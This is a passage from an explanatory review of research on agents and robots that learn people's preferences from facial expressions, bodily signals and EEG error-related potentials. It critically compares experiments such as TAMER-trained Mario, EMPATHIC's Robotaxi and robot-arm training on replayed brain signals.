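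*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) reviews how robots could notice their own errors from people's reactions. Its advice favours the second design. It recommends looking for correlations between reactions and failures instead of trying to derive an intrinsic meaning from each reaction, because too many things other than a failure can cause a reaction.

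Both designs have simpler alternatives. The owner could press a button marked "good" or "bad", and the robot could guess from the task alone that nobody wants broken glasses. Reading her face is useful only if it adds to what the robot learns in these ways. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used software that newer programs have probably surpassed, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest and matter less than what each experiment compared faces with.

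### Looking up a reward for each emotion

Joost Broekens published an early experiment in 2007. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), he gave facial expressions fixed numerical values and added these to the reward that a robot already received from its environment. The robot learned significantly faster than one without the extra reward. The software relied on nine stickers on the person's face to recognise expressions.

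In 2018, Arakawa and colleagues used existing software to label people's emotions and a fixed table to convert the labels into feedback. Cui and colleagues point out that Arakawa's team didn't adjust the table to suit the task, and that they explicitly asked participants to teach with their faces. When someone looks happy on request, the robot learns the same thing it would have learned if she had pressed a feedback button, or less if the software misreads her face.

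Li and colleagues also describe a robot tutor that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. The robot estimated each child's valence and engagement from the face, combined them into a reward, and learned which ways of encouraging the child earned the most reward. It treated the children's feelings as the goal, as in Hibbard's original proposal, rather than as evidence of what they wanted. That may be reasonable for a tutor that has to keep children interested, but the experiment doesn't test whether faces reveal what children want.

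In *Teaching Drones on the Fly* (Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel, 2022), the emotional response was the only feedback. Participants decided which of three finger gestures should send a drone to find a hammer, a book or a bottle. To avoid hardware errors, the researchers replaced the drone with a web page. The participant clicked on a gesture, watched a recording of a real drone flying to one of the objects, and had five seconds to react to the choice in front of a webcam.

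The software estimated the probability of each of seven facial expressions and averaged these over the five seconds. The reward was the sum of these averages, each multiplied by a fixed value: +3 for happy, +1 for surprised, 0 for neutral, −2 for disgusted or afraid, and −3 for angry or sad. A face rated 60 per cent happy, 20 per cent neutral and 20 per cent angry would earn a reward of 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 3, or 1.2. For each gesture, the drone kept an average reward for each object and always chose the object with the highest average.

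Sixteen volunteers completed 21 sessions, giving feedback about 2.5 times per gesture. The drone learned all three gestures in 57 per cent of sessions and two of the three in another 19 per cent. Guessing separately for each gesture would get all three right about 4 per cent of the time, so the drone did learn something from the faces.

However, participants also pressed a button to label each of their reactions as positive or negative. These labels were more accurate than the faces and would have taught the drone faster. With three objects to choose from, two "negative" labels leave only the right one.

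Many of the reactions that participants labelled negative still earned a positive reward, which is a serious problem for the way the drone learns. Every object starts with an average reward of zero. If a participant smiles at a mistake, that object's average rises above zero, and the drone keeps choosing it without trying the others until later reactions pull the average back down. A negative reward for approval does less harm. If someone's approval scores −1 and their disapproval −2, the drone will abandon the right object after one try but return to it once the other two have scored worse. The drone only has to compare one person's reactions with each other, so it can cope with people who show little emotion.

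Pollak and colleagues found large differences between participants. Some people's positive and negative reactions were easy to tell apart, while others' overlapped. A statistical model fitted directly to the seven probabilities misclassified 20 per cent of the reactions. The researchers take these results as a sign that the interpretation should adapt to each person.

### Training a game character with keys and faces

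Button presses can supply the known values that a reaction mapping needs. Li and colleagues asked visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam to train Mario in a version of the video game Super Mario. They recruited 561 people aged 6 to 72 and analysed data from 498. Each visitor watched Mario play for up to 15 minutes, pressing one key to reward him and another to punish him, while a camera filmed the visitor's face. Mario learned through TAMER, a method that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and chooses the action with the best predicted feedback.

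Li and colleagues told about half of the visitors that their faces would also train Mario, with happy expressions counting as reward and sad ones as punishment. In fact, only the visitors' key presses trained Mario, because interpreting faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a busy museum. Some visitors also saw a scoreboard that ranked them against relatives or friends training their own Marios in the same room.

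Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether the visitor had pressed the reward key or the punishment key. They tested it on people whose faces were not in the training data. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What the visitor was told or shown | Visitors | Key predicted correctly from the face |
|---|---|---|
| Use the keys | 109 | 66% |
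| Use the keys and your face | 100 | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a scoreboard | 135 | 73% |
| Use the keys and your face, with a scoreboard | 154 | 78% |

Telling people to use their faces made them exaggerate, especially around the mouth. Competition made nearly the whole face more active and affected the accuracy of the predictions slightly more than the instruction did. The network's predictions were least accurate for people who were neither performing nor competing, the group most like an owner at home.

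To find out whether Mario could have learned from faces, Li and colleagues replayed each session in simulation, replacing every key press with the network's prediction. In the first three groups, Mario did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where people were both competing and performing for the camera, he reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when the simulation used the keys people had actually pressed.

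Even this result depended on key presses. The network processed a face only when the visitor had pressed a key, so it didn't have to detect when a reaction occurred. Mario's situations also came from the original session, in which he had learned from key presses. If he had learned from faces during the session, he would have made different mistakes and perhaps provoked different reactions.

Facial expressions could still be useful when people stop pressing keys to give feedback. Visitors gave a lot of feedback early on and much less later, as people had in earlier studies of TAMER. A trainer who is tired of pressing keys may still grimace when Mario falls into a pit. The simulation couldn't test this because it left out every reaction that came without a key press.

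The score is also not a good measure of what the visitors wanted. It rose at first and then fell, even in the simulations that used real key presses. Li and colleagues observed that after a while, trainers began to teach Mario more complicated behaviour, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned no points. To do this, they had to stop him from always running to the right, which earned the most points. The score may therefore have fallen partly because Mario was learning what his trainer wanted.

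### Learning from reactions that nobody asked for

Robot owners are unlikely to spend hours deliberately making facial expressions to teach their robots. Cui and colleagues designed EMPATHIC to use implicit feedback, the reactions people give without intending to instruct anyone. First, people watch an agent earn and lose known rewards, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from their reactions. Then an agent uses the trained network to estimate rewards it doesn't know.

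For the first stage, 17 people, most of them computer science students, each watched three rounds of a simple game called Robotaxi. A bus drove around a grid, earning $6 for each passenger it picked up and losing $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each round, and kept its earnings or covered its losses. Cui and colleagues hoped this would make viewers want exactly what the score rewarded.

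Cui and colleagues also made the bus drive badly on purpose. After each collision or pickup, it headed for a randomly chosen target, which could be passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and sometimes it switched targets on the way, to surprise the viewers. The researchers told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and didn't ask them to teach the bus or be expressive.

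Before training a network, the six researchers tested whether they could do the task themselves. Each watched the viewers' faces beside a version of the game with the objects disguised as coloured blocks, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guesses.

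The researchers averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one who clearly beat chance. One did worse than chance. The faces therefore contained usable information, but most of the researchers could get little of it from them, even though they had designed the experiment.

They found seven movements useful, including frowns, nods and eye-rolls. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles were very common but not strongly associated with either kind of event, so a table that counts every smile as approval would have given the bus misleading feedback.

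### From a face to a reward ranking

Cui and colleagues used existing software to measure movements of the facial muscles and head in each frame of video. Their network took these measurements from the moment of an event and shortly afterwards, and estimated the probabilities that the event had earned a reward of +6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about the game, so it could not simply learn that passengers are good. This also meant the researchers could use it on other tasks.

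The agent then combined the network's estimates across events. It knew that one kind of object was worth +6, one −1 and one −5, but not which was which, so it had six possible rankings to consider. For each ranking m, it used Bayes' rule in the form

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

where x is the viewer's reaction and q is the event. In practice, P(q | x, m) is the probability that the network gives to the reward that m assigns to the object.

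Suppose the bus hits a roadblock and the viewer frowns. The network gives +6 a probability of 0.1, −1 a probability of 0.4 and −5 a probability of 0.5. Then the bus picks up a passenger and the viewer nods, and the network gives +6 a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. If all six rankings were equally likely at the start, the agent takes each ranking, multiplies the probabilities of the values it assigns to the roadblock and the passenger, and then rescales the six results to add up to one.

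| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Probability of this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.32 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.39 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.03 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.03 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.13 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.11 |

After two reactions, the agent assigns a 71 per cent probability to passengers being the good objects, but it assigns slightly more probability to the wrong ranking, in which roadblocks are worse than parked cars. Cui and colleagues found that viewers' individual movements hardly differed between a loss of $1 and a loss of $5. The agent had more trouble recovering from a strong initial belief in the ranking that swaps these two penalties than from any other initial belief they tried. The error doesn't change how the bus should drive in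 this game, but the kitchen robot would need to know whether its owner was slightly annoyed about noise or very upset about a broken glass.

### What the mapping achieved

Cui and colleagues kept one round from each viewer out of the training data and first tested the mapping on those rounds. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance. However, the network had trained on other recordings of the same people, so it might have learned their individual habits.

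They then tested it live on ten new viewers. As each person watched, the bus updated its probabilities and drove according to the most likely ranking. It did better than a bus driving at random in nine sessions. In seven, the ranking that ended up most likely was one that leads to optimal behaviour. Guessing would achieve this in about a third of sessions, since two of the six rankings, the ones that put passengers first, lead to optimal behaviour. The probabilities settled firmly on these two rankings in only three sessions.

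These viewers were friends whom the researchers visited at home because of the pandemic. They weren't paid and hadn't practised the game, which probably weakened their reactions. The results are moderately encouraging, especially because the network wasn't trained on recordings of these viewers.

In a third test, Cui and colleagues used the mapping on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort objects, earning $2 for each can it put in a recycling bin and losing $1 for anything else. The network estimated whether each face was reacting to something good or bad. The researchers averaged these estimates over each of eight arm movements and across all the viewers, then ranked the movements by their averages. The rank correlation with the true rewards was 0.70.

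This suggests that a mapping trained on one task can work on another. But the mapping wasn't tested on new people, since these viewers had supplied the training data. Averaging over viewers also removed much of the noise that a robot with a single owner would have to deal with.

### What payment, attention and chance leave untested

The researchers paid viewers according to the score, so they had a true reward to check the agent's inferences against. But this also gave every viewer the same reward, so a program that ignored faces and always ranked passengers first would have been right about all of them. A language model could have guessed the whole ranking from the words "passenger", "roadblock" and "parked car". The agent needed the faces only because it didn't know what the objects were.

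A household robot needs to learn preferences that vary from person to person, such as whether its owner would risk breaking a glass to save half an hour. Robotaxi can't show whether faces reveal such preferences, because its viewers all wanted the same thing.

Payment may also have made reactions clearer. Each event immediately earned or cost the viewer money, whereas a robot's owner may barely care which shelf it puts the bowls on. The results with unpaid friends suggest that the mapping can work without money, though those friends were watching a game with an obvious aim.

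The viewers also gave the bus their full attention. The 17 who supplied the training data sat in an isolated room with nothing else to do. An owner who is cooking or reading will miss much of what the robot does, and many of her expressions will be unrelated to it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a robot in a more natural setting would also have to infer whether each reaction was relevant.

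Finally, beating chance shows only that faces carry some information. The experiment did not compare this agent with one that learned from button presses. If people had pressed "good" or "bad" once for each kind of object, the bus could have learned which kind to look for. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same period, but they argue that it takes people no effort to give because they react anyway.

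### Faces and people's own preferences

Sketches have no objective score, so a program that draws has to learn from people's tastes. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

The researchers first tested which expressions went with approval. Seven people rated 30 sketches while software measured their facial expressions. Higher ratings correlated with looking contented (0.58) or amused (0.55), and lower ratings with looking sad (−0.41) or seeming to concentrate (−0.58). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained another network to change the drawings so that people would look more contented and amused, and less sad or focused.

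In the final test, 79 people compared sketches from the new version with sketches from the original, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the new version 2,843 times (62 per cent) and the original 1,770 times. This is stronger evidence that the drawings improved than an increase in smiles would have been, because a program that learns to make people smile might not draw better. For example, the new cats had larger, smiling faces, and people may smile back at a smiling cat.

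Jaques and colleagues didn't compare learning from facial expressions with learning from explicit ratings. Asking for 334 ratings might have improved the sketches just as much, and the pilot study needed ratings to interpret the expressions. The expressions were also a noisy signal of what viewers liked. People smiled at the idea of a machine drawing and at their own image on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Such smiles mostly cancel out over many viewers if they are equally likely for every sketch. But the system learned what viewers liked on average, so it couldn't tailor its sketches to individual viewers.

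Candon, Chen and colleagues studied individual preferences in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (2023). They recorded 194 people playing the arcade game Space Invaders beside a spaceship controlled by a program. In one game, the program helped the player while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it helped only after it had finished. Afterwards, the players reported which behaviour they preferred, if either. The researchers had not told them to expect help or to show what they felt.

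Unlike most of the others, this study compared models that predicted each player's preference from survey answers alone with models that also used the player's facial and bodily reactions. The surveys were a demanding baseline because they asked whether the player liked the partner's behaviour and found it helpful or annoying. Candon and colleagues conclude that nonverbal signals can help an agent understand how people want it to behave.

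This is the most direct support here for the claim that faces add information beyond what people report. But the models only predicted which of two behaviours players had already chosen, and no agent learned anything or changed what it did. The analysis also left out 166 of the 360 people recruited, some because the webcam had captured too little. A household robot would have to work even for an owner who keeps her back to it.

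### Reactions to something else

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who suddenly looked confused and upset because an alien had hit her spaceship and she had lost a life for the first time in the game. Her partner had done nothing wrong, but a program relying only on her face would have treated her reaction as a sign that its latest move was bad.

The game's records can correct this mistake because they show when the player lost a life, so Candon and colleagues also tested models that used information about the game and the player. Similarly, a robot could record when the phone rings or when its owner burns her hand on a pan, and ignore her expression for a while afterwards. It would still miss some causes, such as a worrying message on her phone.

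An agent that knows a reaction is about its own behaviour still has to work out which action caused it. TAMER, the method that trained Mario, treats the delay between action and reaction as uncertain and divides each reaction among recent actions. Suppose 20 per cent of reactions come within one second of the action that caused them, 50 per cent in the next second and 30 per cent in the third. If the owner frowns, the robot assigns 20 per cent of the blame to what it did in the last second, 50 per cent to what it did in the second before and 30 per cent to what it did in the second before that. Some actions that didn't cause the frown get part of the blame, but these errors average out if those actions are as likely to come before a smile as before a frown.

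Cui and colleagues found that reactions in Robotaxi were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Someone who sees a robot's elbow heading for a glass may wince before the glass falls. A method that links reactions only to past events would attribute the wince to whatever the robot was doing earlier.

Learning is harder when delays are longer. Cui and colleagues also tried to train networks to predict how good an action was, including its later consequences, but none did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this was partly because two successive moments could have nearly identical video but different correct answers. For the arm sorting cans, they avoided the problem by averaging each viewer's reactions over a whole movement of less than 20 seconds. None of these experiments covers overnight delays, such as when a robot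 chips a glass in the evening and doesn't see its owner's reaction until the next morning.

### Reactions that fade

A learner also has to allow for changes in how much people react. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two sets of recordings of people throughout an interaction with a robot. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and pressed keys to give it feedback. In the second, 40 people each had a robot photographer take six pictures of them and rated its actions, such as telling jokes and changing its pose.

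In both settings, people's faces tended to become less active over time. The game players moved their faces more when the robot first came over to help, in the third game, than when it last did so, in the fourth. Their faces moved even less in the fifth and sixth games, although by then the robot was also behaving differently, coming over only once at the end. With the photographer, the decline was slight, and people became more expressive within each short series of actions leading up to a photograph.

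Jaques and colleagues also found that the more sketches people viewed, the sadder they looked and the less they seemed to concentrate. Since the system treated both expressions as signs of dislike, it would rate the same sketch lower when a viewer saw it later, even if the viewer's opinion of it was the same.

The same could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the owner winces every time the robot clatters the pans in its first week, but by the third month she only presses her lips together. If the robot judged her dislike by the size of her reaction, it would conclude that she no longer minds the noise. She may have got used to it or given up reacting. To tell which, the robot would need evidence other than her face, such as her answer to a question.

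The researchers didn't train an agent on the recordings, so the recordings can't show whether adding facial expressions to key presses helps an agent learn. The games include both key presses and video, so researchers could test this fairly. They could train one model on a player's key presses and another on both, then check which better predicts the player's later feedback.

### When people know that the robot is watching

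Exaggerating her reactions can help a cooperative owner teach a robot, as it helped the museum visitors. But a face she makes for the robot's benefit is explicit feedback, and making it takes as much attention as pressing a button. Candon and colleagues avoided asking their players to be expressive, partly because being expressive on request can tire people.

Exaggeration can also spoil the training data. A mapping trained on exaggerated faces may detect disappointment only when people scowl, and miss it in an owner who just stops talking. If she exaggerates her reactions in front of visitors, the mapping may rate an ordinary preference as a very strong one.

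Some people will also put on expressions to get their way. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may manipulate it, and that this could harm others. They give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move along busy corridors without disturbing anyone. Someone who always scowls at it could teach it to avoid a corridor, even when a patient there needs something. A mapping trained on sincere reactions cannot represent this, because nobody in its training data scowled to influence the system. A designer would need to model how people choose their expressions, or limit how much any one person's face can change the robot's behaviour.

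### Combining reactions with other feedback

By 2025, Candon had moved away from learning from implicit feedback alone, which she told AIhub was "just so hard". She had also been disappointed by buttons, because when she and her colleagues asked people to give a robot feedback during a game, people were busy playing and rarely pressed them. Her more recent work combines implicit feedback with button presses.

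In an earlier experiment, from 2016, Veeriah and colleagues had an agent choose between grips while learning from a user's face and from manual negative feedback. Li and colleagues report that using the face seemed to reduce how much explicit feedback the agent needed. The result was preliminary and came from a single, well-trained user.

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a combined method on people assembling pizzas with a robot. The robot fetched ingredients, and the person could press a button to approve or disapprove of what it did. The implicit feedback came from the person's actions in the task. For example, if a person keeps reaching for the cheese last, the robot can infer that it should bring the cheese last.

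The method assumes that one set of weights describes both how the person likes to work and how she wants the robot to work. Like reward-rational choice, it treats every signal, including her own actions, as a choice under the Boltzmann model. When she approves of the robot's action, she has chosen it over the robot's alternatives, and when she disapproves, she has chosen any of the alternatives over it. The probability of each piece of feedback is

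P(f⁺ | w) = Σ exp(β · r(a)) over the accepted actions / Σ exp(β · r(a)) over all the actions

where f⁺ is the set of actions that the feedback accepts, w is the set of weights and r(a) is the reward of action a under those weights. This explains why her own actions can be so informative. If she and the robot each have four options, her action picks out one of four, while a press of "bad" rules out only one of four.

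In simulation, combining the two kinds of feedback improved the robot's estimate of what the person wanted. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real people. The experiment supports adding implicit feedback to buttons, but not adding facial expressions, since the robot didn't use them. It also sets a tougher baseline for future systems that read faces, because the person's task actions can be observed without a camera on her face and are often easier to interpret.

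In July 2025, Candon said she planned to add facial reactions and gestures to the method. Her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), argues that traditional robot learning methods often overlook the social context in which people and robots work together. That context matters in cases like that of the player who lost a life.

The experiments described here barely studied voices, which are a natural next step. The agents that learned from people's reactions used their faces and heads. Pollak and colleagues mention work by Sumers and colleagues in which a program inferred people's reward functions from the messages they wrote during a game, but text has no tone of voice. Tone can reverse the meaning of words, as Candon notes of someone who sarcastically tells a robot that it did a good job. A robot would need both the words and the tone,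 because it would mistake the words alone for praise and couldn't tell from the irritation alone what had caused it.

A person's face may also help an agent choose when to ask a question. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes that an agent use implicit feedback to decide when to request explicit feedback. If the owner frowned in the kitchen, the robot would stop with a glass in its gripper and ask whether it was doing something wrong, instead of having to treat the frown as a reward or a punishment. She could tell it to be more careful with the glasses, or say that she was thinking about her brother.

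## Experiments with agents that learn from body and brain signals

A robot's camera can't see its owner's face when her back is turned, and she may smile only to be polite. Sensors on her body avoid both problems. A wristband could record her pulse as the robot reaches for a glass, and a cap of electrodes could record her brain's response when the robot drops one. These signals are harder to fake than a smile, but not necessarily easier to interpret.

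### What the sensors measure

When people sense danger, their hearts beat faster, blood moves from their hands and feet to their muscles and vital organs, and they sweat. Researchers can detect these changes by measuring heart rate, blood volume pulse and skin conductance. For the blood volume pulse, an optical sensor on a finger records how the amount of blood under the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat. This variation shrinks as blood leaves the fingers. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, because sweat helps a weak electric current pass through the skin. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltages from brain activity.

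The three bodily signals mostly reflect arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. The owner's pulse might jump because the robot nearly dropped a glass, a friend called with good news, or she just ran upstairs. A hard task can also raise arousal. *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026) studied 16 people flying a simulated aircraft through rings, and focused on a course with smaller rings because its difficulty raised arousal.

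Suppose the owner's pulse jumps after 60 per cent of the things she loves, 60 per cent of the things she hates and 10 per cent of everything else. If the robot starts with a probability of one third for each, a jump raises both the probability that she loved what just happened and the probability that she hated it to 46 per cent. The robot has learned that the event mattered to her but not whether it was good or bad. To use her pulse as a reward, a designer has to decide whether to count a jump as positive or negative.

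### A driver's pulse as a reward

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), an early experiment of this kind, counted arousal as bad. Four licensed drivers, each wearing a pulse sensor on one finger, steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. Small waves, a sign of stress, tended to occur near walls and in tight turns. In one recording, the waves began to shrink before the car hit a wall. On footage not used in training, the network's typical error was about a third as large as that of random predictions.

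A simulated car then learned to drive by trial and error, with the prediction as an extra reward:

total reward = λ · task reward + (1 − λ) · predicted pulse size

The network could predict a pulse from the car's camera alone, so nobody wore a sensor at this stage. The weight λ sets how much the task matters compared with staying calm. The invented numbers in this table show the effect of λ when the task is to go fast.

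| What the car does | Task reward | Predicted pulse size | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.25 | Total, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast beside a wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Drives slowly in the open | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The real car behaved similarly. McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, the car learned faster with a suitable mix of rewards than with the task reward alone, and λ values around 0.25 worked best. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. They also tried starting with only the pulse reward and phasing it out, which helped the car learn early not to crash.

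To check whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its prediction with a reward for keeping away from walls. On the speed task, the car did better with the predicted pulse than with this reward. They suggest that the network had also learned to detect other dangers, such as turning too fast in a narrow space.

This is good evidence that bodily responses can help an agent learn to avoid crashes, but little evidence that they can help it learn what people want. McDuff and Kapoor scored the car on goals they had chosen, and didn't ask the drivers how they would like it to drive. They also counted arousal as bad, which suits a maze where walls cause the most arousal. But someone who loves fast mountain roads might have the same small pulse waves on every bend, so a car trained on her pulse would learn to avoid the roads she enjoys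 most.

### Detecting an error is not detecting an emotion

Most recent work uses a brain signal called the error-related potential. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, say the brain generates it when a person perceives an unexpected action by an agent they are interacting with.

In *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) recorded this response in a simple task. A square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot then turned its head towards the square or, in about 35 per cent of trials, in a wrong direction. In a second version, a cursor moved instead of the robot's head. After a wrong movement, the EEG differed from its usual pattern, with a dip at about 200 milliseconds and peaks at about 300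 and 500 milliseconds.

To use this response, researchers train a program called a decoder on recordings labelled "error" or "correct". The decoder then estimates the probability p that a new recording contains an error response. A simple reward is 0.5 − p, which is negative when an error is likely and positive when it isn't. Ehrlich and Cheng trained a separate decoder for each of 11 people. On average, the decoders classified 91 per cent of the cursor's movements correctly, but only 69 per cent of the robot's.

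A decoder's alarms become less reliable as a robot improves because, as with the frustration detector, a smaller share of alarms are right when mistakes are rare. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders detected 66 per cent of the robot's wrong movements and wrongly flagged 29 per cent of its correct ones. At those rates, 69 per cent of alarms are right if a robot makes 50 mistakes in 100 actions, but only 11 per cent are right if it makes 5.

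Even a perfect decoder would detect only that the person noticed an error, not how she felt about it. Ehrlich and Cheng's participants had little reason to be upset when a robot looked the wrong way. The owner might notice that the robot has put a fork in the spoon drawer and not mind. She might also hate the noise the robot makes while scrubbing a pan exactly as she asked. An agent that learns well from error-related potentials therefore shows that knowing when people notice mistakes is useful, but not that inferring their emotions is.

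The signal may not reveal preferences either. Every movement in Ehrlich and Cheng's task was clearly right or wrong. They leave open whether the method would work when correctness depends on a person's own judgement, as when an owner chooses between a quick job and a careful one.

### Training a robot arm on replayed brain signals

Two papers from Korea University tested error-related potentials on a harder task. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting obstacles such as a lemon and a cereal box. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used a similar task.

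The baseline in both papers was an arm with a sparse reward, which it received only for completing the task, along with penalties for collisions. Learning from a sparse reward is slow because an untrained arm almost never succeeds by accident. The researchers therefore added feedback from EEG at every step. For each of twelve participants, they trained a decoder on recordings from the other eleven. In the later paper, the arm's reward was

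total reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

where α is the weight on the brain signal. With α at 0.3, a movement that the decoder considers 90 per cent likely to be an error costs the arm 0.12, and one it considers 20 per cent likely to be an error earns 0.09. The earlier paper used 1 − p instead, so even a probable error earned a little.

The table shows how often the arm completed the task. The figures for the earlier paper are from the last third of training.

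| Reward | Kim, Shin and Lee | Kim, Shin and Jang |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0% | 22% |
| Sparse reward plus EEG | 39% | 37% (α = 0.3) |
| Detailed reward designed by hand | 54% | Not tested |

In the later paper, the arm learned faster than the baseline with nearly all twelve decoders, including some that were only moderately accurate. But the standard deviations of the success rates, 38 and 45 percentage points, were far larger than the 15-point gain. The results also depended on the weight, α. At 0.5, the arm completed the task only 14 per cent of the time but had the fewest collisions, much like the car that stayed safe by hardly moving. In the earlier paper, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, but the two weights are hard to compare because the reward formulas differ.

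Kim, Shin and Lee state that they replayed EEG from an existing dataset, and both papers cite Ehrlich and Cheng's study as its source. The people in that study had watched a robot turn its head. Nobody watched the arm as it learned to carry a can, so no one's brain responded when it hit the cereal box.

The meaning of the results therefore depends on how the program chose which recording to play after each movement, and neither paper gives a rule for this. The program may have played an error recording whenever the arm did something that the researchers had defined as a mistake. In that case, the useful information came from their definition, and the EEG added realistic noise. The experiments would then show that an arm can learn from feedback as unreliable as decoded EEG, but not that it learned anything from a person's opinion of its movements.

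Alternatively, the program may have played the recordings in order, whatever the arm was doing. The feedback would then have contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and any gain would need another explanation. For example, random rewards might have made the arm explore more.

Shuffling the recordings would help test this. If the arm learned just as well from shuffled brain signals, their content could not explain the gain. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) shows why such controls matter. After each training trial, participants saw a display of how engaged they were, based either on their own EEG or on random numbers. Average error fell by 7.2 degrees with real feedback and 6.9 degrees with random feedback, so the EEG feedback would have looked effective without the random-feedback group.

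### Live feedback from people

Other researchers have decoded error-related potentials while people watched a robot. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used these signals to control a robot as it chose between two objects. Ehrlich and Cheng also mention a follow-up study in which a robot adapted where it looked, based on responses they decoded from its human partner during the interaction.

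*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) compared brain signals with button presses as feedback. Six people watched a simulated robot arm move a block around a wall to a target. Three gave feedback through EEG, and three pressed "y" for a correct movement or "n" for an incorrect one. The system learned from this feedback which movements people considered correct, then used this to guide the arm's early attempts. The EEG feedback significantly sped up learning, and the arm performed about as well as with button presses.

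With only three people in each group, the study could easily have missed a large difference between the two methods. Also, a green arrow showed participants the correct direction before each movement, so they weren't expressing preferences of their own. The program had already calculated the shortest path to draw the arrow, so it could have given the arm the same feedback without any people.

Some researchers replace EEG with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) trained models to judge how well an agent was performing from the brain signals of people watching it. Participants rated watching as less mentally demanding than demonstrating the task. The study didn't use the signals to train an agent.

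### Brain signals and generative models

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, tried to detect whether people were satisfied with computer-generated images. Ten people each rated 130 images as satisfying or unsatisfying while wearing an EEG cap. The best decoder classified about 81 per cent of their judgements correctly. Satisfaction with an image is closer to a preference than an error-related potential is, because people can reasonably disagree about it. But Zhang and colleagues excluded images that the same person rated differently a moment later, so the decoder didn't have to classify judgements that people were unsure about.

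They then used the decoder to control an image generator. If the decoder classified the viewer as unsatisfied, a language model criticised the image, rewrote the prompt and ran the generator again, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 per cent. In these tests, five people rated the images by hand, so the ratings didn't come from the decoder.

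However, the comparison was with the first image, and the language model might have improved the images without any brain signals. The EEG determined only whether the system tried again, not what it changed. A fair test would include a system that always rewrites the prompt five times and another that stops at random. The system also didn't learn a reward function, so it started from scratch with each new image.

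*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording EEG from the annotators who compare language models' answers, using the signals as further evidence of their preferences, and penalising answers that provoke negative feelings. It argues that the extra cost should be marginal, but reports no experiment on this. Annotators already state their preferences, so the EEG would be worthwhile only if it helped predict something their choices don't show, such as how strongly they prefer an answer. In the EU, inferring their feelings this way would probably also break the ban on emotion recognition at work.

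Asking people whether they feel good or bad may still be more practical than inferring it from body or brain signals. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that chose images to improve people's mood. The system could use EEG for other tasks, but for this one it relied on participants' ratings of how pleasant each image made them feel. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

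### Would a button be better?

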